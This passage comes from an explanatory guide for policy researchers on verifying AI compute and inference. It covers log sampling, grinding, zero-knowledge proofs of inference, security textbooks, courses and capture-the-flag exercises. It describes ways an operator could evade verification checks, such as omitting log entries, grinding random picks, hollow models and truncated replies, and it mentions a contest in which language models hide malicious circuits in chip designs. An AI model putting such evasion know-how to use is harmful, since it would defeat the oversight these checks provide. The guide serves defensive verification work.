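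If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, each pick has a 1 − *f* chance of being true. The chance that all *n* picks are true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, that chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The verifier needs to rerun only 0.03% of the operator's work to have this chance of catching at least one of the 10,000 false replies.

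The size of the log does not appear in the formula. Three thousand checks work as well on a billion entries as on 10 million, provided the false share is the same. But if the false share shrinks, the result changes quickly:

| False share of the log | False replies in 10 million | Chance of catching one with 3,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | Almost 100% | About 300 |
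| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 3% | About 300,000 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching at least one violation takes 3/*f* random checks, where *f* is the fraction of events that break the rule. Sampling therefore suits rules that an operator would have to break many times to gain anything. It is nearly useless when a single violation matters, since 3,000 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding one forbidden reply among 10 million.

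Repeated checks help against an operator who keeps cheating. If an operator falsifies 0.1% of the log, a verifier making only 300 checks a month has a 26% chance of catching them in a given month, but a 97% chance over a year. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checks between rival states, relies on this effect. It uses the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's idea of a covert adversary, one that wants to cheat without anyone noticing. Such an adversary has to escape every check, and it will hold back if the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

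The 95% figure depends on three assumptions, and the formula gives no warning when one of them fails.

The checks assume that the log is complete. An operator who leaves 10,000 forbidden replies out of the log has an *f* of zero and passes every check. This is a small version of the problem of undeclared workloads. In the working draft, network taps would therefore hash the servers' traffic, as in the traffic-hashing scheme. The operator would label each hash with the job it belongs to, and the verifier would treat these labels as untrusted claims.

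**The random choice comes after the commitment.** An operator who knows the picks in advance can make sure that those entries are true. When no verifier is present to choose, many schemes calculate the picks from a hash of the committed data. The operator can still cheat by making a trivial change to the data, seeing which picks result, and trying again until they miss every false entry, which cryptographers call grinding. With a 5% chance of escaping per attempt, this takes about 20 attempts on average.

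Protecting against grinding can require many more samples. Song's design is meant to catch providers who falsify at least half of the computation. If providers couldn't retry, seven random checks would catch them 99% of the time. But Song assumes that a provider might retry up to 2⁶⁴ times and wants a far smaller chance of error, so the design takes 105 samples in each of three groups. *Seal, Then Sample*, a system by Lim and Yong, checks only a few blocks of a model. According to Song, grinding it takes 12.5 milliseconds, so it needs an outside source of randomness. In the log example, the verifier can avoid the problem by choosing the random numbers itself after it receives the root.

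**Outputs are reproducible.** An honest reply has to come out the same when the verifier reruns the computation. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* why this often fails. AI chips usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can change with the software routine, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. If this changes one word of the reply, everything after it changes too.

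If 0.1% of honest replies fail to match, 3,000 checks of an honest operator would produce about three mismatches on average. An operator who falsified 0.1% of the log, and whose honest replies always matched, would produce the same number. The verifier can avoid this by requiring software that always gives the same result, but Song cites a system, Verde, whose reproducible software slows inference on one chip by 58% to 98%. The verifier can instead accept small differences, which lets some false replies through. If the comparison detects only half of the false replies, the chance of catching the operator in the example falls from 95% to 78%.

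The working draft also notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a stray bit flip or a fault in the checking software, and that the mismatch alone doesn't show which. It says the parties need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Otherwise, a cheater can blame a malfunction, or a real malfunction can break the agreement.

### What zero-knowledge proofs of inference cost now

Rerunning a request requires the model's weights, which an operator may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to share them. Physicists have explored such proofs for inspecting nuclear warheads.

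Xia and colleagues outline the method. The prover writes the computation as a large set of equations over whole numbers, then convinces the verifier that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. This takes a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model. The guarantee covers only the equations, so a reader has to ask separately whether they describe the computation that matters.

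In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released a research prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg's Sable and Song's FlashProve-Next also appeared in November 2026. Song is an independent researcher, and FlashProve-Next is not an Anthropic product despite its name.

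The figures for Anthropic's system come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The table compares them with those for the other systems, with zkLLM, from 2024, as a reference point. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

| System | Model | Reported proving cost | Hides the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
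| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 72 times ordinary processing per chip, 94 times at the heaviest load | Yes | Help Net Security |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary processing | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B: 0.6 billion parameters | About 103 times ordinary processing, checking only a sample of the work | Designed to, but the proof of this is incomplete | Song |
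| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times an ordinary training step | Yes | Xia and colleagues |

These ratios are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. FlashProve's baseline is Llama 4 Maverick running in lower precision on eight H100 chips with vLLM, a common serving program. Solberg compares Sable with a serving engine built for the same integer model that Sable proves. The parameter counts can also mislead. FlashProve's 400-billion-parameter model uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token, and the prover's work depends mainly on those. Companies also publish claims that are harder to check. Xia and colleagues list 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model from a start-up called Attestable, and note that the source is a vendor's blog post. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable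 calls these alpha results.

Proving times have still fallen considerably. Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, though unlike zkLLM, Sable does not hide the weights. Proofs of training are further behind, as VeriLoRA's figure shows, and compute thresholds mostly concern training.

A ratio of 72 rules out proving every reply, but a verifier can combine proofs with the sampling described above. If FlashProve's ratio held for the operator's traffic, proving 3,000 of 10 million replies would add about 2% to the operator's computing bill. The working draft on checks between states sets a target for the whole verification system of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At FlashProve's reported speed of about 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about eight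 hours. Checking the proofs would take about 14 hours on 24 processor threads. Commercial requests are often much longer than 1,024 tokens, and the largest commercial models may use more parameters per token.

Operators can cut the computing time much further if they give up secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the operator commits to the intermediate values and reveals only those along a path through the model, together with the weights on that path. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole computation.

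The word "proof" is also most likely to mislead people about secrecy, because many cryptographic proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each Sable proof reveals some values from inside the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. If an agreement required a company to provide Sable proofs for a secret model, the proofs would gradually reveal its weights.

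Even a valid zero-knowledge proof may not apply to the model that customers use. FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services normally run in floating point. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. This suggests only that the two ways of calculating diverge, not that anyone had swapped the model. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For the proof to apply to the model customers use, an operator would have to serve them the whole-number version.

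A proof may also cover only part of the reply. By default, FlashProve checks one token per proof. An optional setting checks the whole reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg adds that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve will accept the shortened version.

A proof of inference doesn't show how much computing took place, either. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack by Gong, Liu and Li, which uses a nominally large model whose weights are so simple (many are zeros, for instance) that running it takes very little work. The proof is still valid because the reply came from the committed weights. If a verifier used such proofs to account for every chip in a data centre, the operator could claim that chips were busy when they were free for other work.

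### Questions for any scheme, and when to ask a specialist

A researcher with no training in cryptography can put these questions to the designers of any scheme and expect answers in plain language:

- What exactly does a valid proof or signature establish, and is that what the rule requires?
- Who holds each secret key, and what happens after someone steals one?
- When does the verifier receive the commitment, and who chooses the sample afterwards?
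- If the operator left something out of the log, what would reveal it?
- How often does an honest operator fail the check, and what happens then?
- How much can an operator get away with every time?
- What could somebody learn by collecting thousands of proofs?
- Which model, hardware and baseline does the cost figure refer to?

Good papers state openly how much an operator could cheat without being caught. Song states that with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. A negotiator can weigh that trade-off without following the mathematics.

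A policy researcher needs a specialist when the answer depends on whether the mathematics or the code delivers the stated guarantee. Sable, for example, calculates with numbers that wrap around at about 2.1 billion, like the hours on a clock. If an intermediate value passes that limit, the equations can still balance even though the computation was wrong, and a cheating prover could exploit this. Solberg's defence is a set of limits on every step, and only an expert in proof systems could tell whether one is missing.

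Policy researchers still need an expert when a system is labeled "formally verified". FlashProve's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security properties. According to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and no formal tools cover the program that generates the proofs. Song reports 696 machine-checked declarations but also lists what they leave out, including the link between the abstract design and the code that implements it.

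A policy researcher should ask a cryptographer before recommending a scheme that uses a new protocol, combines standard tools in a new way, or is meant to hide secrets from a state that wants them. If the scheme also uses attestation, the researcher should ask a hardware security engineer too, because the cryptographer may not know how hard it is to extract a signing key from a chip.

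## What can be learned from textbooks and university courses?

Textbooks prepare a policy researcher to ask such questions, because they describe how earlier seals, meters and keys have failed. They are written for engineers and students, so a policy reader has to choose chapters carefully. Several standard textbooks are free.

### Anderson on seals and warheads

The broadest of them is Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020). About ten of its 29 chapters are directly relevant to verification. All the chapters are now free to download, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the Cambridge security group.

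Anderson's chapter *Security Printing and Seals* is a good place to start. It describes three levels of inspection for banknotes and documents. Primary inspection is done by a member of the public or a new cashier, who has no training and little motivation to find a fake. Secondary inspection is done in the field by a trained person with whatever equipment they can carry. Tertiary inspection is done by experts in a laboratory. Forgeries usually pass the first and almost never pass a well-designed third, so the main challenge is to make them detectable at the second.

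An inspector who visits a data centre to check seals on sensors is making a secondary inspection. A reviewer can therefore ask what equipment the inspector carries, and whether any seals go back to a laboratory. Anderson writes that most seals are still fairly easy to defeat, and that an attacker who defeats them can defeat the whole system, however good its cryptography.

The chapter also shows that a failed attack can be poor evidence of security. When British banks introduced a hologram of Shakespeare on their cards in 1988, its makers told Anderson that a large security printing firm had failed to copy it, even with a spare set of the plates. Seven years later he bought a similar hologram at a flea market in Singapore.

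Anderson's warning about automatic checks matters even more for AI verification. Bank staff and forgers both learn a banknote's secret features gradually. But a thief who steals a vending machine and reads out its software gets a complete description of its checks, and will do it faster the next time. Detection software that a verifier installs in the prover's data centre has the same weakness, so a proposal should explain what happens after the prover has copied it.

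Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* covers a field where governments have spent enormous sums to prevent one kind of failure. He notes that it is tempting to multiply probabilities, so that if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking separately should all miss it only once in 100,000 times.

In 2007 the US Air Force flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. The Air Force had five checks to prevent this. Handlers compared the missiles with an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew did not wait for that inspection to finish, and did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown the warheads were real. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them. The navigator didn't look at the wing that carried the live missiles. Nobody missed the weapons for 36 hours. The airmen had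 replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. Anderson concludes that people rely on others and slack off.

Multiplying the probabilities of failure is correct when the failures are independent. Random samples from a log are independent by design, but successive human checks may not be. When a verification proposal counts several layers of protection, a reader of this chapter would ask whether the same contractor, software or habit could defeat two of them at once.

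Anderson also gives a small worked example of an authentication code, which is used to check that a message is genuine. A commander sends orders as three-digit numbers, with even numbers for one target and odd numbers for another. A genuine order leaves a secret remainder, in this case 12, when divided by 337. An enemy who knows the method but not the remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of inventing a valid order. Once the enemy has seen a genuine order, adding or subtracting 337 produces another valid number, and because 337 is odd, the new number always means the other target. The code therefore gives fairly good protection against invented orders but none against altered ones. Sensor readings can be assessed in the same way, by asking how hard it is to forge one from nothing and how hard it is to change a real one.

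Two other parts of the book help with defining the adversary. *Locks and Alarms* describes four intruders, from an unskilled thief to a state agent with ample resources and possibly skilled insiders on his side. His government is considering having him steal plutonium. The economics chapter covers incentives, such as who bears the loss when a system fails and whether that party could have prevented it. A chip maker whose products sell on speed, for example, bears little of the loss if a treaty's verification fails.

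The chapters on physical tamper resistance and side channels are more technical, but they are worth attempting for a reader who wants to know whether a chip can keep its signing key secret. In the 2008 edition's chapter *Physical Tamper Resistance*, Anderson lists devices from phone SIM cards to the security modules in vending machines, and calls many products on the market "simply pathetic".

### Threat modelling, cryptography and hardware

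Shostack's four questions take a few minutes to learn, and the book is useful for practice in drawing diagrams and finding threats. The 2014 edition is still current, since the second edition, Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2027), comes out on 2 February 2027. Shostack says about half of the second edition is new or substantially rewritten, including two chapters on large language models and one on trust boundaries, added because his students struggled with them.

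The chapter on attack trees is one of the most useful in the old edition for policy readers. Shostack is moving it from the printed book to the book's website, along with about five other chapters and his lists of attacker types. *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling* has the contents of both editions, with links to the chapters he has moved.

He writes mainly for people who build software, but others can follow him. Michael Whitener, a law firm partner who reviewed the first edition for privacy professionals, admitted that the title first made him want to avoid the book. He was glad he read it and thought it had a lot to offer beginners.

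The choice of cryptography textbook depends on how much mathematics the reader can tolerate. Aumasson's *Serious Cryptography* (2024) is a 376-page practical guide to hash functions, encryption and public-key methods, and its publisher rates it intermediate to advanced. It opens with attack models and security goals, which a reader must understand to interpret any claim that a system is "secure".

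Boneh and Shoup's free book *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (2023) goes further, with chapters on digital signatures, proving properties in zero-knowledge, and threshold cryptography, which splits a secret key so that several parties have to cooperate to use it. Something like this would suit a verifier and a prover who both distrust a single key holder. In the preface, they write that beginners can skip the detailed proofs on a first reading, because a short explanation of the idea follows every security theorem. Appendices cover the number theory and probability. Rosulek's *The Joy of Cryptography* (2021) is a gentler, free undergraduate text, though it is also about proving security.

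*The Hardware Hacking Handbook* (van Woudenberg and O'Flynn, 2021) teaches hardware security from the perspective of someone attacking a physical device. It starts with threat modelling and attack trees, then covers fault injection, which disturbs a chip so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit, and power analysis, which infers secrets from the electricity a chip draws. A reviewer with more than 13 years of hardware hacking experience calls it one of the most complete introductions to the subject (Hackaday, *Books You Should Read*, 2022).

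A policy reader can skip the laboratory chapters and read the first chapter, the introduction to power analysis, the real-life cases and the final chapter on countermeasures and certification. The equipment appendix lists options for every budget, which shows that states are not the only ones who can extract a key from a chip. But the book's targets are small embedded devices such as a cryptocurrency wallet, so a successful attack on one is weak evidence of what it would cost to attack a data-centre AI chip.

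The table gives the current editions. The reading times come from O'Reilly's online library and are for a reader who doesn't stop to take notes or look things up.

| Book | Current edition | Free? | Listed reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Third, 2020 | Yes, all chapters | 43 hours 39 minutes |
| Shostack | First, 2014 | Only the chapters he moves to the website | Not listed |
| Aumasson | Second, 2024 | No | 10 hours 44 minutes |
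| Boneh and Shoup | Version 0.6, January 2023 | Yes | Not listed |
| Van Woudenberg and O'Flynn | First, 2021 | Chapter 8 and the companion notebooks | 15 hours 39 minutes |

### University courses open to outsiders

Anderson's website also has 15 free videos from a security engineering class at Edinburgh, which he describes as being for master's students and fourth-year undergraduates. Someone discouraged by the book's 1,232 pages could watch these first and use the book for reference.

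MIT's course on secure hardware design comes closest to what a reviewer of chip proposals needs. Its public *Reading List* has 11 lecture topics. It begins with side channels and transient execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor does in advance on a guess and then discards. It then covers hardware security modules (dedicated devices for storing and using keys), physical attacks, and Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip corrupts the data next to it. Later lectures cover trusted execution environments and ways to test hardware designs. This order helps because readers learn about the attacks before the protected environments that have to withstand them.

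The background reading is a set of slides from 6.191, an MIT course on how computers work, from logic gates up to processors. Someone without an engineering degree will probably need to spend time on these slides first. A standard MIT course takes about 12 hours a week, so the full course would take roughly 170 hours over a term. Outsiders can read the slides and many of the papers in much less time, but no one marks their work, and some readings are available only through MIT's library.

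Dan Boneh, a co-author of the graduate textbook, also teaches *Cryptography I* on Coursera. The lectures cover encryption, message integrity and key exchange, and require some familiarity with probability. They do not cover digital signatures or zero-knowledge proofs, the tools that matter most in verification research. A reader with little time would do better to learn hash functions from Aumasson and then read Boneh and Shoup's chapter on signatures, skipping its proofs.

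### What AI governance courses teach about security

Many people enter the field through a short course. The best known is probably BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, which is free, requires no technical background, and takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour small-group discussion. 80,000 Hours lists the course among its top recommendations for people considering technical governance.

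Security has a small place in BlueDot Impact's course. BlueDot's *The Proposal Landscape* shows that in August 2026 the titles of the six units covered the state of the frontier, power and policy windows, competing proposals, race conditions, contested questions and careers. None mentioned security, hardware or verification. The nearest reading in the third unit was *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on using chips as a policy lever. BlueDot's *Finding Your Leverage Point* shows that in May a page on the prospects for international governance, where verification would naturally fit, was still labelled "wip" (work in progress). BlueDot has lengthened the course from 25 to 40 hours since July, and teaching fellows can raise security in any unit, so some participants may learn more about it than the titles suggest.

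An earlier BlueDot Impact curriculum covered more. *Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements* assigned a paper on monitoring computation to verify compliance with rules about large training runs and a survey of emerging cryptographic technologies, with an optional article on information security. These were all in one unit with less than two hours of required reading, enough for participants to learn that the ideas exist. *AI Governance Course*, a self-paced programme from the same community, also mentioned information security and privacy-preserving verification when introducing treaties.

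BlueDot's list for July 2026 has courses on strategy, governance, technical AI safety and biosecurity, as well as a project sprint, but no separate security course. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program*, which runs from September to December 2026, covers topics including energy, chips and data centres, and participants can question outside experts every week.

The 40-hour BlueDot course reasonably spends its time on institutions and policy, which newcomers also need. But 80,000 Hours advises people to consider gaining deeper expertise in hardware or information security, which they will have to find elsewhere. Someone who finishes the course will know where verification fits among the policy options, but would still need most of the reading below to question a particular verification scheme.

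### A staged path without an engineering degree

The hours in this table are estimates. They allow roughly two to three times the listed reading time for the books, plus time for the exercises. Readers who have studied mathematics or computing will need less time.

| Stage | Reading | Estimated hours | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversaries | Anderson on opponents, economics and metering; Shostack's opening chapters and attack trees | 20 | Write a threat model of a household electricity meter before reading Anderson's chapter on metering, then see which attackers are missing |
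| 2. Physical evidence | Anderson on nuclear command, seals, tamper resistance and assurance | 15 | Take a proposal with several layers of checks and name one cause that could defeat two of them |
| 3. Cryptography | Aumasson; Boneh and Shoup on signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, without the detailed proofs | 40 | Calculate how many random checks give a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.5% of a log (about 600), and say when the answer would be wrong |
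| 4. Chips | Anderson on side channels; MIT's slides on security modules, physical attacks and trusted execution environments; four chapters of van Woudenberg and O'Flynn | 30 | For each attack in MIT's list, say whether a data centre's owner could try it from a keyboard or would have to touch the chip |
| 5. Proposals | Two published verification proposals | 25 | Annotate them, then compare the notes with an engineer's assessment |

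The total is 130 hours, or about six months at five hours a week. Someone who will stop early gains the most for their time from stage 2, because it needs no mathematics beyond multiplying fractions. Readers who only brief officials could skip stage 3 if they already know what a signature does and doesn't prove.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suits the last stage because it proposes several mechanisms briefly, and leaves the reader some work to do. One suggestion is that such mechanisms could let outside auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. After the first four stages, a reader should be able to write notes like these in the margin:

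- The evaluation covers the model on the chip, which may not be the model that customers use.
- The company will worry that the auditor's software copies the weights, and the auditor will worry that the company has altered the software. Who inspects it, and how?
- The result probably reaches the auditor as a signed report, so it depends on the chip's key and on the maker that certified it.
- An auditor who can ask unlimited questions may learn more about the model than the company intended.

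The same proposal treats fast communication between chips as a key requirement for training advanced models, and therefore as a useful point for verification. Readers should write a note beside that sentence asking how long it will remain true, since start-ups have trained smaller models over ordinary internet connections.

The reader can then look up how Ansari rated the same mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Where the reader thought a mechanism was ready and Ansari thought it needed research, the explanation usually identifies something the reader didn't know. The ratings are one engineer's opinion, so a disagreement is not always the reader's mistake, and Baker and colleagues' discussion of attacks on several of the same mechanisms provides a second check. Another text to annotate is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford with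 sections of two or three pages each on cryptography, AI hardware and whether anyone can verify the hardware itself. It also covers inspectors and other human sources of evidence, which engineers tend to neglect.

### What reading leaves out

*What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* shows what a newcomer can learn from about 100 hours of reading. A graduate student working near quantum computing hardware wrote it in about January 2021, after reading that hardware experts could help with AI policy. The student's map of the work is sensible and covers forecasting progress in chips, advising governments, helping companies make checkable commitments, and meeting the hardware needs of safety-focused AI laboratories. The post also lists small experiments for testing one's fit and includes a career plan with fallbacks. The student acknowledges that it contains very little about security.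 On mechanisms for verifiable claims, it lists the hardware recommendations from Brundage and colleagues but does not assess them.

The student was deciding on a career, so this was not a failure. The 100 hours also went to a broad survey. Spending them on the first three or four stages above would probably have taught the student more about security but led to a worse career plan. This is a single case, written by someone with an unusually strong physics background.

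The post also shows how quickly product knowledge goes out of date. It included a list of companies making AI chips that compute with light, which the student deleted in June 2023 as "quite out of date". The textbooks have the same problem. Anderson finished his third edition in 2020 and the hardware handbook appeared in 2021, both before NVIDIA released the H100, the chip that much of the current discussion of confidential computing depends on. Their accounts of how attackers think have lasted well, but a researcher needs the maker's current documents and recent attack papers to understand the protections on a particular chip.

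Some knowledge is never published. The student found it hard to judge the state of light-based computing because so many start-ups were secretive, and had to point readers to a sales video. Anderson wrote his nuclear chapter entirely from public sources and remarks that a surprising amount of nuclear security know-how is public, but chip companies have less reason to publish how they store root keys or who can approve a change to a design. Anderson learned how confident the hologram's makers were because a bank had sent him to visit the factory.

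Reading also doesn't correct people's mistakes. At first the student thought that one more hardware expert would add little to existing forecasts, though the post also mentions the counterargument that specialists notice what others miss. A commenter who had worked on hardware projects at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at AI Impacts, a research group, disagreed with the student. The best public forecast relied on the sale price of chips, which leaves out power, data centres, storage and networking, and it did not use an industry roadmap that was pessimistic about energy costs. The student had read the forecast and cited the same roadmap elsewhere in the post, but had not connected the two.

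A reader of textbooks faces the same risk with an attestation scheme. The tests in the table catch errors only where someone has already published an answer. 80,000 Hours says a single substantial and widely read analysis of a technical policy issue can quickly establish its writer as credible, so a newcomer may gain a reputation before anyone competent has checked the work. The commenter also found it hard to get much time with hardware experts, even while working on hardware questions professionally.

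## What do capture-the-flag exercises and hardware labs add?

A player in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest finds out within seconds whether an answer is right, while someone learning from textbooks can stay wrong for months. The player receives a file or the address of a practice computer, usually with few instructions, and searches for a hidden string called the flag. Players score points by entering the flag on the contest's website. After the contest, players and organisers often publish write-ups that explain each solution and the weakness behind it.

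Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, describe two main formats. In a Jeopardy contest, players solve separate puzzles for points. In an attack-defence contest, teams break into each other's network services while protecting their own. Beginners usually start with Jeopardy puzzles, which come in six common categories, and most of these correspond to a task in verification:

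- Cryptography puzzles contain a weak or misused cipher, like a sensor that handles its keys badly.
- Forensics puzzles ask players to reconstruct events from files, memory and network records, much as an inspector would with a data centre's logs.
- Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. A prover would want to do this before letting a verifier's software into its building.
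- "Pwn" puzzles contain a programming error that lets an outsider take control. They show why an attestation report listing approved software is little comfort if the software has such an error.
- Web puzzles concern websites and online services.
- Miscellaneous puzzles cover everything else, often new technology.

### Platforms, contests and boards

picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs, is probably the easiest place to start. It began as a yearly contest for students, and the university later kept the puzzles open all year because people wrote in to say that they wanted to learn without competing. It is now part of the free CyLab Security Academy. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, count 561 puzzles and more than a million registered users.

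Two other free sites each go deeper into one area. pwn.college, from Arizona State University, gives each learner a practice computer in a web browser and concentrates on how programs fail. Cryptopals is a series of exercises in which learners write code to break badly built encryption. It has no scoreboard and offers little help, so it suits people who can already program.

Hardware contests are much harder to enter. Hack@DAC runs alongside the Design Automation Conference, a meeting for chip designers. Teams look for the many security flaws that the organisers have deliberately put in a chip design. SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest @ Design and Automation Conference (HACK@DAC)* describes a qualifying round followed by a 48-hour final in San Francisco. Kanuparthi and Khattri (2025), in *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses*, present the contest alongside Intel's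 work on a public catalogue of common hardware weaknesses, which a policy researcher can browse without entering the contest.

In newer contests, entrants use AI. SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) required teams to build AI agents that attack chip designs with minimal human help, and to submit a two-page abstract with preliminary results to qualify. In IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, some teams use language models to hide malicious circuits in a design and others try to find them. This is close to the case that worried Baker and colleagues, in which a chip designer colludes with the prover. But the contest uses small benchmark circuits, so finding every hidden circuit there shows little about whether a team could do the same on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

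Teaching boards let one person run a side-channel experiment at a desk. The best known are the ChipWhisperer boards, made by a company founded by O'Flynn, co-author of *The Hardware Hacking Handbook*. Each board has a small processor that encrypts data with a secret key and a circuit that measures how much power the processor draws. The learner records the power drawn during many encryptions and uses statistics to test guesses about the key.

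A common type of encryption key has 16 bytes, and each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try. Power measurements let the learner test one byte at a time, which takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. The key leaks even though the cipher works correctly. Someone who has seen this happen will understand why physical access to the chip matters so much in an attestation scheme. As with the handbook's small devices, success in the lab is weak evidence that the same attack would work on a data-centre chip.

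| Option | Cost | What a beginner needs | The idea it makes concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Free | Almost nothing | Input that the designer didn't expect can make a system reveal a secret |
| pwn.college | Free | Patience with typed commands | A harmless program with too many permissions can be dangerous |
| Cryptopals | Free | Some programming | A strong cipher fails when people misuse it |
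| Hack@DAC and similar contests | Mainly time, plus travel for finalists | Ability to read chip designs | A chip can be insecure before anyone manufactures it |
| Side-channel teaching board | From about the price of a textbook to several hundred dollars | Some programming and basic electronics | A device can leak its key while working correctly |

For most policy researchers, the cryptography and forensics puzzles on picoCTF teach the most for the time they take, while the hardware contests are better suited to engineers. Researchers who write about on-chip mechanisms would learn more from an afternoon with a teaching board than from the puzzles, ideally alongside someone who owns one.

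### A misused cipher

In a beginner's cryptography puzzle, a sensor in a data centre might send the verifier one word a day, either TRAIN or INFER. To keep the word secret, the sensor moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a separate secret number, going back to A after Z. With the numbers 4, 22, 3, 15 and 2, TRAIN becomes XNDXP.

This cipher would be unbreakable if the sensor picked five new random numbers every day. Some set of numbers turns any five-letter word into XNDXP, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about which word was sent. In the puzzle, however, the sensor uses the same numbers twice. The player has two coded words, XNDXP and MJITT, and knows from an old press release that the cluster was running inference on the second day, which suggests that MJITT stands for INFER. Counting forward from I to M, from N to J and so on gives the five secret numbers. Subtracting them from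 XNDXP gives the flag, TRAIN.

The sensor's weakness was in how its secret numbers were chosen, so its maker could still truthfully have advertised an unbreakable cipher. A policy reader who has solved the puzzle will want to know what stops a real device from repeating its secret numbers, for example after a power cut.

The same cipher also lets someone alter a message undetected, which matters more to a verifier. The data centre's operator already knows whether the cluster was training, so it has reason to change the message but not to read it. An operator who knows that XNDXP stands for TRAIN can move each letter by the distance between TRAIN and INFER, and send MJITT instead. This works without knowing the secret numbers, even if the sensor chooses new ones every day. Encryption hides a message, but showing that nobody has altered it takes a signature or an authentication code. A proposal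 that describes its sensor readings only as "encrypted" has therefore left out the protection that the verifier needs most.

### Do people learn from CTFs?

The evidence is encouraging but thin. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) examines an introductory security course at a university in Singapore that used capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles as homework. Of the 120 students, 37 took part in the study, and only two of those 37 had played a CTF before. One assignment had eight puzzles on ciphers and hashing, and the other had 15 on networks and software flaws.

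Students with higher CTF scores tended to have higher marks in the rest of the course. The correlation was 0.50 when the score included optional puzzles and 0.31 when it did not. The compulsory puzzles did little to distinguish between students because the median student got full marks, with almost a month to finish and mostly free hints. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the puzzles taught students anything. Good students may have done well at both.

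Some students also seem to have shared answers. In eight cases a student entered a flag that belonged to a different puzzle, and in two of those cases the student had not yet unlocked that puzzle.

Vykopal and colleagues also summarise earlier research. Leune and Petrilli surveyed ten undergraduates before and after a two-week CTF and reported stronger practical skills, but ten is a very small sample. Chothia and Novakovic found that students who captured more flags also wrote much better explanations of the same puzzles. This suggests that capturing a flag was once a fair sign of understanding, at least when students did the work themselves.

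Reviews of the wider literature add little certainty about how much people learn from these exercises. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), which covers school programmes, reports that one programme had an average success rate above 70% and that more than 90% of students in a series of camps said they understood cybersecurity better afterwards. But a success rate depends on how hard the puzzles are, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned. *Applications of Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* (2023) found that only a minority of papers on cybersecurity training stated what the training was meant to teach. *CTF for education* (2026) still lists measuring how well different formats work as a task for future researchers.

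The people in these studies were mostly school pupils and computing students, so it is only a guess that solving 50 puzzles would make a policy researcher better at questioning a verification proposal. The guess is reasonable for narrow points, such as the reused numbers above, but weaker for judging a whole system.

### Where puzzles and proposals differ

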